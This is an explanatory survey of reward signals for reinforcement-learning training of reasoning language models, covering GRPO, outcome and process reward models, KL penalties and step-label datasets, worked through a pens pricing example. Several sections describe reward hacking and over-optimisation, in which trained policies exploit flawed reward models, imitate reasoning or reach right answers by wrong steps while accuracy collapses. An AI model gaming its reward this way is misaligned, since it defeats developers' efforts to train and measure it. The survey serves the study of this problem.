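# Reward signals for training reasoning language models: outcome, process, implicit and data-based rewards

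## Reward signals in reinforcement learning, and how they are classified

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. Each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and training changes the program so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers first used it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly to make answers helpful and harmless, with rewards based on people's preferences between answers. More recently, they have used it to teach reasoning, which means working through a mathematics problem or programming task in writing before answering. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) name OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the milestones of this shift. Rewarding correct, checkable answers was enough to produce long written reasoning that included planning and self-correction.

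Developers have to express whatever they want from the model through the reward. The reward can come from a program that compares the model's answer with a known one or runs its code against tests. It can also come from a second model that reads the solution and estimates whether it is right, as a whole or line by line. These sources differ in cost, in how much they reveal about a solution, and in the mistakes they make. Training can magnify those mistakes because it is in effect a search for whatever scores well.

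### The training loop

Training starts with a model that can already write and a set of prompts, which for reasoning are mostly problems. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem. Because the draws are random, the same policy produces different rollouts for the same problem, and training depends on that variety.

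In the standard vocabulary of the field, the prompt plus the tokens so far make up the state, and the next token is the action. Appending the token gives the next state, so no chance enters except through the policy's own sampling. Zhang and colleagues write the aim of training as the maximisation of an average:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here x is a prompt, y is a rollout sampled from the policy, R(x, y) is the rollout's reward, and θ is the set of policy parameters, the numbers that training can adjust. E is the average over prompts and rollouts.

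In each round of training, the trainer takes a batch of prompts, samples several rollouts for each, scores them, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the tokens of good rollouts become more probable and those of bad rollouts less so. The changed policy then produces the rollouts for the next round. In its pure form, this loop never shows the policy a reference solution, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate chosen texts. A policy that never produces a good rollout therefore has none to learn from, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, accordingly stress how much the results depend on the model that training starts from.

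Rewards differ in when they are given. An outcome reward is a single number given at the end of the rollout, with zero at every earlier token. A process reward assigns a number to each step of the reasoning, and some methods assign one to every token. Outcome rewards are the easiest to obtain and explain.

The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout or step did than a baseline expectation. The oldest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, uses the raw reward without a baseline. That works on average, but the updates are noisy because every rollout with a positive reward is made more likely, even on a problem where the policy nearly always succeeds. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual choice for language models, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward from each point in the text. The critic gives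 every token its own baseline, but running and training it alongside the policy takes considerable computation.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops the critic. The trainer samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the group serves as its own baseline. If rollout i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token of the rollout receives this same advantage.

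Accounts of GRPO disagree about where the reward comes from. Pan and colleagues describe it as replacing the reward model with a fixed rule, whereas Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Post-Training*, have a reward model score each output in the group. GRPO removes the critic, but its formula needs only one reward value per rollout, which either a rule or a reward model can supply.

GRPO keeps PPO's safeguard against large updates. Trainers usually make several small updates on the same batch of rollouts, so the policy soon differs from the version that generated them. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio w of the token's new probability to its old one, then maximises the smaller of w·A and clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, where A is the advantage and clip keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage has risen in probability from 0.10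 to 0.13. Its ratio is 1.3, above the limit of 1.2, so raising its probability further does not increase the objective for this batch.

### Four solutions to one problem

A small invented problem makes the arithmetic concrete. Pens cost 2 dollars for three; what do twelve pens cost? The right answer is 8 dollars. Suppose the policy writes four solutions:

- A: 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8.
- B: 12 ÷ 2 = 6, 6 + 2 = 8.
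- C: 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × 3 = 12.
- D: 12 × 2 = 24.

Solution A finds the number of three-pen sets and multiplies it by the price of a set. B reaches the right number by a calculation that makes no sense. C starts correctly but then multiplies by the wrong quantity. D treats 2 dollars as the price of one pen.

A reward for the final answer gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training will therefore make B's reasoning more likely by as much as A's.

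Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes a larger advantage. When a fraction p of the group is right, each right rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Both have magnitude 1 when half the group is right. If only one of four rollouts is right, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, while a single success among sixteen gets +3.87. Some trainers skip the division and use the leave-one-out rule, which subtracts from each reward the average of the other rewards in the group. In the pens group, this gives A and B +0.67 and C and D −0.67.

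If all four solutions had ended in 8, or none had, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero, so the policy would learn nothing about the problem from the group. (The formula strictly gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) A problem is therefore useful only while the policy sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, requires at least one right and one wrong rollout in each group, according to Pan and colleagues. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* how this affects the choice of problems. The reward carries little information if problems are too easy or too hard, and a problem that was useful in one round may be worthless in the next because the policy keeps changing.

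### Right answers, wrong steps

B halves the number of pens and adds two, which gives the right price only for twelve pens. This flaw does not affect the reward. A wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right is a trace error, and the benchmark paper *PRIME* (2026) describes the result as a "lucky guess" that training reinforces. This is true whether a fixed rule or a trained model compares the final answer with the reference, because neither checks the steps.

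How much harm this does depends on the other problems. If the same policy uses B's method to price fifteen pens, it gets $9.50 instead of $10, so the reward penalizes the method. Over thousands of varied problems, a coincidence specific to one will probably have little effect. The faults that persist are those that regularly lead to right answers, such as guessing among a few plausible values or making an unjustified leap that usually turns out to be true.

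C shows a different problem, credit assignment, which is working out which steps caused a final success or failure. C's first step is correct and identical to A's, but the advantage of −1 applies to every step of C. If A and C are equally long, their upward and downward pushes on that shared step cancel. The correct first step then gets no net push, while B's wrong first step becomes more likely because no other solution counteracts it.

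Credit assignment improves over many groups. If openings like A's lead to right answers more often than openings like B's, they receive more positive advantages, and the policy shifts towards them. Outcome rewards can therefore assign credit statistically, but the longer the solution, the more steps share one reward. Kumar and colleagues locate the problem in long responses. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) attributes part of it to GRPO and most related methods, because spreading one reward evenly over all tokens ignores their different roles in a chain of reasoning.

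Scoring B 0 for its error would help. Scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 would give A +1.73 and the rest −0.58, so on balance training would reinforce the correct opening and discourage B's. But C's correct first step would still get −0.58 because of its second step. Only a separate reward for each step can distinguish the two, and that requires someone or something to judge each step.

### Reward hacking and the drift penalty

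Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. It can happen whenever the reward is a proxy for the real aim, as it nearly always is in practice. Pan and colleagues list several observed forms: solutions that imitate thinking without solving anything, solutions with too few or very short steps, meaningless repetition, and correct answers reached through incorrect logic. B would count as a case on that list, but a single case like B is only luck. It becomes hacking when training makes the model produce such cases regularly.

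The typical sign of a misleading reward is that it keeps rising while accuracy falls. *SeRL* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes its own practice problems and treats the majority answer among its own attempts as correct. When the developers removed a filter that discarded problems of unsuitable difficulty, the average reward rose throughout training, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems with known answers, dropped sharply after about 100 steps. The model's answers to problems that were too hard for it were inconsistent, so the majority answer was an unreliable guide to the correct one.

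When the reward comes from a trained model, that model has learned from only a tiny sample of the possible solutions, since even short ones can be written in an astronomical number of ways. As the policy changes, it writes texts less and less like that sample, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Some of its scores will be too high, and training pushes the policy towards the texts that receive them. Pan and colleagues cite 2023 simulations by Gao and colleagues in which optimising a learned stand-in for the true reward too hard lowered the true reward.

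A common countermeasure is a penalty for drift. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one that training started from, as a reference. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from it:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

In this formula, π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to the rollout, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.07 for a rollout that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference. For a rollout that is a thousand times as probable, it lowers the reward by 0.69, which is most of a reward of 1. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own rollouts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. Many versions of GRPO subtract the penalty from the training objective instead of from each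 reward.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models need the penalty, and Zhang and colleagues call its role "a highly controversial topic". Defenders say that without it, long training runs become unstable or the policy collapses into writing nearly the same thing every time. Critics say it restricts the policy too much. One compromise is to replace the reference from time to time with a recent snapshot of the policy, so that the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues write the GRPO objective without the penalty, while Pan and colleagues include it, as do Kumar and colleagues.

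The case for the penalty should depend on the source of the reward. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which a reward model is reliable, but this matters little when the reward is an exact comparison with a known answer. The argument that the penalty stabilises training applies in both cases. Even with a reward model, the penalty is only a partial defence, because Pan and colleagues report that policies still find flaws to exploit within the distance it allows.

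### Model-centric and data-centric signals

Rewards can be classified by what the trainer uses to score a rollout. With a model-centric signal, a trained model provides the score. The model may score the whole solution (an outcome reward model) or each step (a process reward model), and it may generate a written assessment before the score (a generative reward model). Implicit rewards are also model-centric, since they are computed by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to the same text.

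A data-centric reward comes from data outside any scoring model: a reference answer, a set of tests, a written rule or a body of text. For the pens problem, it might come from comparing each final number with the stored answer, 8. A model-centric reward might come from a network trained on many solutions marked right or wrong, which might give B a score of 0.7.

The two kinds of reward tend to fail differently. A trained model can score any solution, even one without a reference, and can comment on the steps, but its score is an estimate and the policy can learn to exploit the errors. A comparison with stored data is harder to exploit, but it works only where the data exist and measures only what they cover, which in the pens example is the last number.

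Some signals are hard to classify. A reward model learns from labelled examples, so it also depends on data, but the trainer does not consult those examples when scoring. Some systems use a trained model only to decide whether an answer matches the reference, for example whether "8 dollars" and "$8.00" are the same. The reference still determines which answer is correct, so these rewards are better classed as data-centric. Rewards based on the policy's own agreement or confidence use neither outside data nor a separate scoring model, and are best treated as a separate category.

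### How the surveys divide the field

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues classify rewards differently, as verifiable, generative, dense or unsupervised. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, and generative rewards come from a model that writes critiques or judgements. Dense rewards are given during the solution as well as at its end. Unsupervised rewards need no human labels. The classes overlap because they are based on different criteria, namely what does the judging, how often, and with what labels. For example, a model that writes a critique of every step gives rewards that are both generative and dense.

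They also use "data-centric" much more narrowly. They apply it only to rewards drawn from large unlabelled corpora, such as a reward for predicting the next token of ordinary text, and to a related method in which a model writes its own training data and is rewarded for its later performance. They classify rewards for matching a reference answer as verifiable. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), Liu, Zeng and colleagues instead use "data-centric techniques" to mean ways of selecting and filtering the examples used to train a reward model. These techniques produced a set of 80,000 preference pairs, but the reward itself still comes from a model.

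Pan and colleagues divide reward signals into three classes: model-based, rule-based and self-reward, which is feedback that the policy gives itself. They rate the risk of reward hacking as medium for model-based rewards, low for rule-based ones and high for self-reward. These ratings are overall judgements from the literature. Rule-based rewards resist hacking best, but they are also the sparsest. The table shows where some common signals fall.

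| Signal | Side of the split | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model scores each step | Model-centric | Dense | Model-based |
| Log ratio of two models' probabilities | Model-centric | Dense | Model-based |
| Match with a reference answer, or unit tests | Data-centric | Verifiable | Rule-based |
| Prediction of the next token in unlabelled text | Data-centric | Unsupervised, "data-centric" | Closest to rule-based |
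| Majority vote among the policy's own answers | Borderline | Unsupervised | Self-reward |

Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, classifies rewards along several dimensions instead of in a single list. These include source (human or automated), format (a number, a written critique or something implicit) and granularity (outcome or process). Wu also separates model-based rewards from model-free ones, which come directly from preference data, tools or rules. This split is close to the one between model-centric and data-centric signals, except that Wu counts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as model-free. DPO trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and the log-ratio reward was developed from it.

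Other surveys use variations of these categories. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) sorts reward models by granularity, form, and whether they score solutions singly or in pairs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes discriminative models, which output a number, from generative and implicit ones. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) classifies rewards as rule-based or data-driven, numerical or non-numerical, explicit or implicit, and general or fine-grained. It uses "data-driven" for reward models trained on human feedback, which are model-centric by the definition above. Because labels vary between surveys, checking how a reward is computed is safer than relying on its name.

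### Three meanings of "implicit reward"

The word "implicit" causes the most confusion. In the sense that matters for training on steps and tokens, an implicit reward is a scaled log ratio:

implicit reward = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The implicit reward has the same form as the drift penalty with the sign reversed, but the model in the numerator, π, is usually different. In the penalty, π is the policy, and the ratio measures how far it has moved from the reference model. In the reward, π is typically a model trained to distinguish good solutions from bad ones, and text scores higher when π assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. Some methods use the policy itself as π in the reward.

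Kumar and colleagues use the term differently, for rewards inferred from user behavior, such as upvotes, clicks, how often users accept suggestions, or how long they spend in a session. Such data are plentiful and cheap to collect, but Kumar and colleagues warn that a model trained on them may learn to hold users' attention at the expense of quality or truth.

Yang and colleagues use the word for a reward that acts through the selection of training data. The model writes many solutions, a filter keeps some, and the model trains on those by ordinary imitation. The update uses no numerical reward, but the filter serves as one by choosing what the model learns from. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of STaR, a 2022 method that keeps the solutions whose final answer is correct. In the pens group, STaR would keep A and B and train on both, so it has the same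 blind spot as the outcome reward. It would discard C and D but, unlike GRPO with its negative advantages, would not directly make them less likely.

From here on, "implicit reward" means the log ratio only.

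## Outcome reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a problem and a proposed solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. Training it requires no human grading of solutions if the problems have known answers.

### From answers to labels

To build an ORM, a developer has a language model write many solutions to each problem in a training set. A script compares each final answer with the stored one and labels the whole solution 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The developer then trains a second network to predict the label from the text. In the pens example, A and B would get the label 1, and C and D would get 0.

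The second network is usually a language model with a small extra output layer, which produces one number after each token. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. For a solution of T tokens with label r, the loss that training minimises is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ [r · log pₜ + (1 − r) · log(1 − pₜ)]

where pₜ is the predicted probability of success after token t. This is the cross-entropy loss in the per-token form that Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats as standard. When the label is 1, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11, a prediction of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

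The same label applies at every token, even at the start of a solution, when the outcome is undecided. Suppose many training solutions begin the same way and a fraction q of them end in the right answer. If the model predicts success with probability p after that opening, the average loss there is −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. The best prediction after any opening is therefore the fraction of solutions with that opening that succeed. PPO's critic, which estimates a value function, makes the same kind of prediction.

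Solutions A and C both open with "12 ÷ 3 = 4", and one of them succeeds, so on those two examples the best prediction after that step is 0.5. The prediction should rise if the next tokens are "4 × 2" and fall if they are "4 × 3". Real solutions seldom share exact wording, so the network has to generalise from similar openings. The success rates also depend on the model that wrote the training solutions. A stronger policy might reach the correct answer from an opening that usually led the original model to a wrong one, and the ORM would then underrate that opening.

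### The first verifiers

The design goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI called their model a verifier. The term "outcome-supervised reward model" appeared a year later, when Uesato and colleagues compared such models with ones trained on step labels. For their study, Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, each taking two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. They kept 1,000 problems for testing and trained on the rest.

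The generator that produced the solutions was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for two passes over the training problems, because more passes made its samples too similar. It generated 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier was trained on these for a single pass. The verifier performed best when it was initialized as a copy of the generator and trained on next-token prediction alongside verification. The default loss was squared error, which is also smallest at p = q, and switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

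Cobbe and colleagues also trained a version that made one prediction at the end of the solution. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the per-token version overtook it. They suggested that judging every token encourages a model to attend to the reasoning instead of memorising the right answers. The end-only version nearly caught up once they added dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, so much of the per-token advantage may have come from reduced overfitting.

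At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that made one attempt. The gain was about the same as from a 30-fold increase in model size. However, judging by parameter counts, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes roughly seven times as much computation as one attempt by the large model. With small training sets, the verifier didn't help.

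Accuracy improved as the verifier ranked more candidates, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues took this to mean that a wider search eventually turns up solutions that fool the verifier. Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the answer helped, since the others can outvote a single wrong solution. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, or about the top 30 of 3,200. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which suggested to them that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues.

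### Scores learned from preferences

Reward models for chatbots usually learn from comparisons, because a helpful reply has no stored answer to match. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives each response a score and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores. If y_c is the chosen response to prompt x and y_r the rejected one, the loss is

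L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first response is σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the predicted chance and the loss unchanged.

A Bradley-Terry score has no meaning by itself, whereas an ORM score of 0.9 is an estimated 90% probability that the solution is correct. The difference hardly matters for ranking solutions to the same problem, and GRPO also removes any constant offset when it subtracts the group's mean. An absolute probability is useful for judging a solution alone, for example when a developer wants to discard all solutions below a threshold.

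Developers can also combine answer labels with a comparison loss, as *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models. The developers trained the reward model on 618,000 problems in English and Chinese, each with six sampled solutions labelled by whether the final answer was correct. They dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. The loss compared every correct solution with every incorrect one for the same problem, so a problem with k correct solutions supplied k(6 − k) pairs. Lambert observes that some researchers reserve the name ORM for the per-token design, while others apply it to any verifier trained to predict correctness. The Qwen model is an ORM only in the looser sense, because its labels are based on outcomes but its output is a ranking score.

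### Selecting solutions and rewarding them

Best-of-N selection samples N solutions and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A natural alternative is a majority vote among the same N solutions, which needs no reward model. On seven English-language benchmarks, the smallest Qwen2.5-Math model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 56.9 percent with one attempt. With eight attempts, it averaged 60.6 by majority vote and 64.5 when the reward model chose. For the largest, with 72 billion parameters, the figures were 68.2, 70.2 and 70.8. The reward model's average advantage over voting was thus only 0.6 points for the largest model, although Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe selection by reward model as substantially better almost everywhere. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, selection by reward model scored 80.1 with the largest model, compared with 80.8 for a single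 attempt and 84.9 for the vote.

ORMs can also serve as a reward during training. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), DeepSeekMath, the model introduced with GRPO, learned from ORM scores. Because training changes the policy, a flaw in the scores can affect thousands of successive updates, whereas selection only picks among the outputs of an unchanged policy.

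An ORM may add little in training when the answer is known, because it only estimates a label that a script can look up. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using PPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding an ORM's score to the reward for a correct answer gave about the same accuracy on competition mathematics as the answer reward alone. They explained that the ORM supplied no extra information.

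An ORM is more useful where the checking script is unreliable, because it can accept correct answers that the script misses. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) compared several checkers on 250 problems whose answers come in awkward formats. One widely used rule-based checker accepted only 38.6 percent of the correct solutions. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 91.7 percent of them at a lenient threshold, but it also accepted 46.4 percent of the wrong ones.

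### Combining the score with a check

Qwen2.5-Math used both signals. Let r_m be the reward model's raw score and let r_v be 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The reward was

r = σ(0.5 · r_m) + (r_v − 1)

The first term always lies between 0 and 1. A correct solution receives this value as its reward, and an incorrect one receives this value minus 1, which lies between −1 and 0. Every correct solution therefore scores above every incorrect one, and the reward model's score affects only the ranking within each group.

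The table shows the effect with invented scores for the pens solutions. It also gives the GRPO advantage, which was +1 or −1 when the reward depended only on the final answer.

| Solution | r_m | σ(0.5 · r_m) | Answer check | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 | +1.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | +0.92 |
| C | −1 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.62 | −0.85 |
| D | −3 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.82 | −1.13 |

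The formula also helps when all rollouts pass or all fail, where the answer check alone gives zero advantages. In such groups, r_v − 1 is the same for every rollout and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean, but the σ terms still differ. If the group consisted only of C and D, their rewards would be −0.62 and −0.82. C would rank first, which is sensible because it started correctly.

However, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.10 in this group. C's advantage becomes +1, the same as a correct solution's in a group split evenly between right and wrong, so training makes a wrong solution more likely based only on the reward model's score. Such groups were probably uncommon in the Qwen training, at least at first, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues kept only problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts and sampled 32 solutions to each.

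Tao and colleagues developed a similar scheme called HERO. It rescales the reward model's scores into one narrow band for wrong solutions and another for right ones. In the main setting, the bands ran from −0.05 to 0.05 and from 0.95 to 1.05. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. After training on 2,000 easily checked problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 62.0 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent when trained with the rule alone and 56.4 percent with the reward model alone. The extra weighting accounted for 1.2 points of HERO's result.

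A plain weighted sum of the two signals scored between 55.9 and 58.7, which was no real improvement on the rule alone. This fits what Gao, Xu and colleagues found when they added an ORM score to an answer reward, and it suggests that how the signals are combined matters a good deal. The strength of the reward model mattered less, since replacing HERO's 7-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter one left the results nearly unchanged.

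### When the score rises and quality falls

The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates is an early case of over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the quality it stands for gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in the simulations mentioned earlier, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality would have required vast numbers of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised responses against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

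They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at log d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. For best-of-N with N candidates, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5 for 400 candidates. The best-of-N formula, fitted on data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

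Larger proxies and more comparison data gave higher peak gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attributed the fall in true quality mainly to the policy's drift away from the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy learns to score them higher and continues to do so well past the point where length helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any increase in the score is real, so true quality rises more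 slowly than the score but still rises.

These experiments used general instructions and GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. Their measurements agreed with the predicted dependence on M. Adding comparisons therefore helps little, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. They included mathematics and code prompts, but selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy.

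Training runs on mathematics show the same rise and fall, sometimes in a drastic form. Tao and colleagues trained on AceMath-7B-RM's scores alone, using problems whose answers are hard to check. The average reward climbed from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from about 75 percent at step 50 to below 20 at step 100 and practically zero at step 150. On easily checked problems, the same reward model caused no collapse, and accuracy settled near 80 percent. The reward model had itself learned from problems with checkable answers, so the collapse came on material unlike its training data, as the 2022 explanation would predict. (Their main results include a model trained on the same reward and the same kind of hard-to-check data that scored 79.6 on MATH-500, presumably from before any collapse.)

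Giving the reward model the right answer doesn't prevent the problem. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model that reads the reference answer along with the solution. When this model was kept fixed during training, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58 percent to below 52. The team then kept training the reward model alongside the policy, teaching it at each step to prefer a solution that a strict rule had accepted over an altered version with a wrong answer. This prevented the collapse, but the reported gain in average accuracy was only 0.54 points. DeepSeek-R1's developers cited collapses like these among their reasons for relying on rules.

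Neither group plotted accuracy against KL divergence, so their results support the general pattern but don't test the formulas. Other work casts doubt on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), where the judge reasoned in writing before it scored, a policy of 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and one of 4 billion around step 320. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, although steps and divergence measure different things.

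KL divergence may also be a poor warning sign. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent while the proxy reward rose, and the estimated divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

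### Why solution B can score highly

Over-optimisation comes from errors in the learned score, but even an ORM without errors would give the finished solution B a score of 1. An ORM predicts whether the final answer is right, and B's answer, 8, is right. The score might well be low after "12 ÷ 2 = 6", since few solutions recover from that step, but it would rise again once the right number appeared.

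Real ORMs sometimes do better than this because they are imperfect. Most of them don't see the reference answer and have to judge from the text, where bad reasoning is a useful clue because it usually leads to wrong answers. Cobbe and colleagues show an example in which their verifier gave a low score to a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. They considered the low score correct, even though it contradicted the training label. They hand-picked the example, so it doesn't show how often such scores occur.

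As an ORM improves, it relies less on the steps to judge the answer. If it can calculate the price of twelve pens, it can identify 8 as correct, and the steps add no information about the label. Supplying the reference answer, as Hong and colleagues do, has much the same effect.

A comparison loss doesn't solve the problem either. Yang, Zhang and colleagues wanted their reward model to give feedback on the quality of reasoning and intermediate steps. But each of their training pairs contained a right answer and a wrong one, so A and B, which both reach the right answer, would never be paired. The network could learn to score A above B only from comparisons with solutions like C and D. If it happens to score B higher because of its style, B gets the higher reward under the Qwen formula, and training reinforces B more strongly than the sound solution, A.

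## Process reward models and how their step labels are made

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, so it can give solution B a low score for halving the number of pens even though the final answer is right. But training a PRM requires a label for every step, and a script that compares final answers can't supply those. Most research on PRMs has been about other ways to get step labels.

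A step is the piece of text that the developer chooses to score as a unit. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Many later systems split a solution at its blank lines. These steps can vary widely in length, because some models leave a blank line after every equation and others put a whole argument in one paragraph.

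### Correctness, value and advantage

A step score can mean three different things. Correctness is a judgement on the step itself, given the problem and the earlier steps. Value is the probability that a particular policy will reach the right answer if it continues from this point. Advantage, applied to a single step, is the change in value that the step causes:

Aₜ = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ is the problem together with the first t steps, and V(sₜ) is its value.

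Suppose the policy solves the pens problem half the time from scratch, and three-quarters of the time once it has written "12 ÷ 3 = 4". Solution C then gets these scores:

| Point in solution C | Correct? | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | – | 0.50 | – |
| 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | Yes | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 × 3 = 12 | No | 0 | −0.75 |

All three scores separate C's sound first step from its faulty second one, which the outcome reward couldn't do. The advantages add up to −0.5, the final result of 0 minus the initial chance of 0.5, so advantage scoring in effect divides the overall result among the steps.

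The meanings give different scores for solution B. Suppose the policy still reaches 8 in three of eight attempts after writing "12 ÷ 2 = 6", because it sometimes corrects the error. The value then falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and rises to 1 after "6 + 2 = 8". The advantages are −0.125 and +0.625, so the nonsensical second step gets more credit than any step in C, and only a correctness score counts against B at the end.

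### Human labels and PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people read model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, and mark each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step was correct and made progress towards the answer. A neutral step was correct and easy to check but made no progress, and everything else was negative. The labels mix correctness with some judgement of progress, although the scoring rule that worked best counted neutral steps as positive.

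The labellers knew the right answer but had no worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method. For the main phase, the team admitted only people who matched the researchers' labels on at least 75 percent of 30 screening questions. They stopped labelling each solution at its first negative step. The resulting PRM800K dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Because 4,500 of those problems came from MATH's test set, only 500 test problems remained for evaluation. Many later studies use these 500 problems, known as MATH-500.

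The team chose most of the solutions by repeatedly training a PRM on the labels collected so far and picking solutions that it scored highly but that had wrong answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling them was likely to improve it. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. It also skewed the dataset toward wrong answers, with only 14 percent of the labelled solutions ending in the right one.

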